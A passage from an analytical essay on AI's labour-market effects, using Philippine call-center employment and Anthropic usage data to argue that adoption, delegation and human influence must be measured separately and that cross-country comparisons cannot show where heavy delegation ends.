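An analyst who treats the two countries as stages would predict that call center employment in the Philippines will fall as it did in the rich countries, but later. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace tasks that workers there once did. Revelio Labs provides stronger evidence from within middle-income countries. Before ChatGPT, call center employment there moved in step with other office jobs. Since then it has stalled or declined, while other white-collar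 employment has kept growing. A general slump would have hit both, so something specific to call centers probably changed, though it need not have been AI.

But the Philippines may be on a different path. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. With that gain, employment rises by about 4 percent if the volume of work grows by 20 percent, but falls by about 4 percent if it grows by only 10 percent. Two countries could therefore use the same technology in the same way, yet employment could rise in one and fall in the other because only the first is winning contracts. Philippine firms might also move into work that AI handles less well, such as complex support or supervising automated systems.

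Jobs may also have moved from rich countries to the Philippines, partly because of AI. Economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that work can move between countries more easily once language is less of a barrier. If jobs did move, the Philippine gain is partly the same event as the loss in rich countries, and comparing the two as separate units makes no sense. Relocation can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave the worldwide total unchanged, and Revelio Labs found that the total is falling.

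| Explanation | Who now handles calls that staff in rich countries used to answer | What Philippine employment should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage of one path | Mostly AI systems | Fall, as AI takes over outsourced calls too |
| Different path | Mostly AI systems, while Philippine firms win other work | Grow if demand rises faster than productivity |
| Relocation | Staff in the Philippines, often with AI assistance | Grow until little work is left to move |

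All three processes could be happening together. The figures may not conflict, because they come from different sources, the Philippine total covers more than call centers, and Revelio Labs' series runs into 2026. Not all lower-cost countries share the Philippine pattern. In *QA*, an interview about Jamaica's outsourcing industry, Sharma (2026) describes a plan to win back 10,000 jobs.

A later fall in Philippine employment would not prove that the country had been at an earlier stage, because US policy could also cause one. US politicians and regulators have proposed measures to bring call centers home, and The Straits Times notes that clients might postpone expansion before any rule takes effect. Researchers could better separate the explanations by following individual contracts and recording how many of each client's calls AI systems, domestic staff and offshore staff answered before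 and after the client adopted AI.

### Adoption, delegation and influence

Even a correct forecast of call center jobs would not show whether people are losing control. The available data cover three quantities that can change independently. *Adoption* is whether a unit uses AI at all, *delegation* is how much of its work and decision-making it hands over to AI, and *influence* is people's ability to change what happens.

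Delegation can rise a lot while adoption stays constant, as it did at Anthropic between February and August 2026. The company would have answered yes in both months if the Census Bureau had asked whether it used AI in any business function. Delegation also has several parts, including automation and autonomy. A user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task but almost none of the decisions, so the request counts as highly automated with little autonomy. A country's use of AI could therefore become more automated each year just because people asked for more translations.

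People can delegate a great deal to AI and still keep their influence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so the people who delegate most may often be those best able to notice a mistake.

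Influence might also decline while people formally remain in charge. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. These delays show that people there still make decisions, but they also give the company a reason to let agents wait less often.

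No survey of AI use measures influence directly, and the obvious statistics are ambiguous. If managers overrule an agent in 1 percent of cases, the agent may be very good or the managers may have stopped checking. Suppose two firms each let AI make 80 percent of their purchasing decisions. One has kept its buyers and could take back the work within a day, while the other dismissed its buyers two years ago. Data on adoption and delegation would look the same for both, but the second firm has much less influence over its own purchasing. To see the difference, a researcher would have to ask how long each firm would need to take over the work from AI or, better, observe each firm trying to do so.

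People's opinions about their prospects are no substitute for tracking what happens to them. In a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage records of about 9,700 people, those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Like the typing example, this compares different people, so it does not imply that any of them would become more secure by delegating more. The survey also included only active Claude users, so people who had lost a job and stopped using Claude were less likely to take part.

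### No oldest site

A chronosequence needs old sites: an ecologist can use one to predict that a field will become an oak wood only because oak woods already exist. No country has yet lost human influence to AI in the way the gradual disempowerment thesis describes, so nobody can observe the supposed last stage and check how it differs from the earlier ones. Economic history does not supply a comparable case, because countries that industrialized late could study Britain, which had already industrialized.

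Without such a country, data from the early stages fit very different endings. Let $d$ be the share of decisions that a country delegates and let influence be 1 when it delegates nothing. Two possible curves are

$$I_1=1-0.1\,d,\qquad I_2=1-0.1\,d-0.9\,d^{10}.$$

At $d=0.3$ both curves give 0.97, and at $d=0.5$ they differ by less than 0.001. At full delegation, people keep 90 percent of their influence under the first curve and none under the second. If no country delegates more than half of its decisions, no realistic survey could tell the curves apart, however many countries it covered.

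Even a firm that delegates almost everything to AI can't show what happens to a country that does so, because the firm is part of a larger society. If agents do most of the work at one company, human customers can still leave, human judges can still rule against it, and its former employees can find work elsewhere. Those outside checks would weaken if every company, court and ministry delegated to the same degree.

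Researchers have to study the far end of delegation with models instead. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers enter their own assumptions about how capable and widespread AI will be, then calculates the resulting US economy in 2030. In scenarios where AI raises growth to as much as twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. In scenarios with unprecedented growth, wages and job prospects for knowledge workers suffer. These results depend on the model's assumptions about which tasks AI takes over, and researchers cannot check them against any existing economy. They also cover only economic outcomes such as wages and jobs, so a society could match the richest scenario whether its citizens were firmly in control or largely powerless.

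### What a comparison is still good for

A cross-section can rank units by how exposed they are now, because this doesn't require predicting their future. A government could use the ranking to find the occupations or regions where AI already does the most work and watch those first. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) describes such a measure, which Anthropic's economists expect to be most useful while the effects of AI remain ambiguous.

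The ranking still depends on how exposure is measured. Only two of a data entry worker's nine tasks appear in Claude's usage data, which suggests low exposure. But one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of the working day, and Claude usually succeeds at it. When Anthropic weighted tasks by time and success, data entry became one of the most exposed occupations. Microbiologists ranked lower after the weighting, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

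Leading firms can also suggest what to look for elsewhere, even if not every company will become like Anthropic. An analyst can treat the shortage of attention as a hypothesis and check whether staff at a hospital or a bank that has recently begun to use agents can still read what those agents produce. If the shortage appears there too, despite different work and slower growth, it is more likely to be a general result of delegation.

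The best argument for acting on a cross-section, despite its faults, is that waiting can do more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent if the warning is correct. It is worth taking whenever the warning has more than a 10 percent chance of being right, which is far less certainty than a scientist would require. If the loss is irreversible, a long record of one country's decline would be excellent evidence, but it would come too late to help that country. Even if one unusual firm is only six months ahead, its experience could give others time to prepare.

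This argument holds only if the warning is right about the direction of the trend. A government worried about delegation might have read the 2025 country comparison as evidence that heavier AI use leads people to delegate less, and promoted AI for that reason. That policy could have increased delegation. Precautions are safer if they help whichever way the trend goes, such as keeping staff who can take over from an AI system or requiring firms to log which decisions they delegate.

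A comparison made today can also serve as the first wave of a longer study if the researchers keep a list of the firms and can find them again. They would need to record when each firm first let an agent act without approval, which model it used, and what it did with the people who had made those decisions. Much of this would be hard to reconstruct in 2028, especially for firms that had closed by then.
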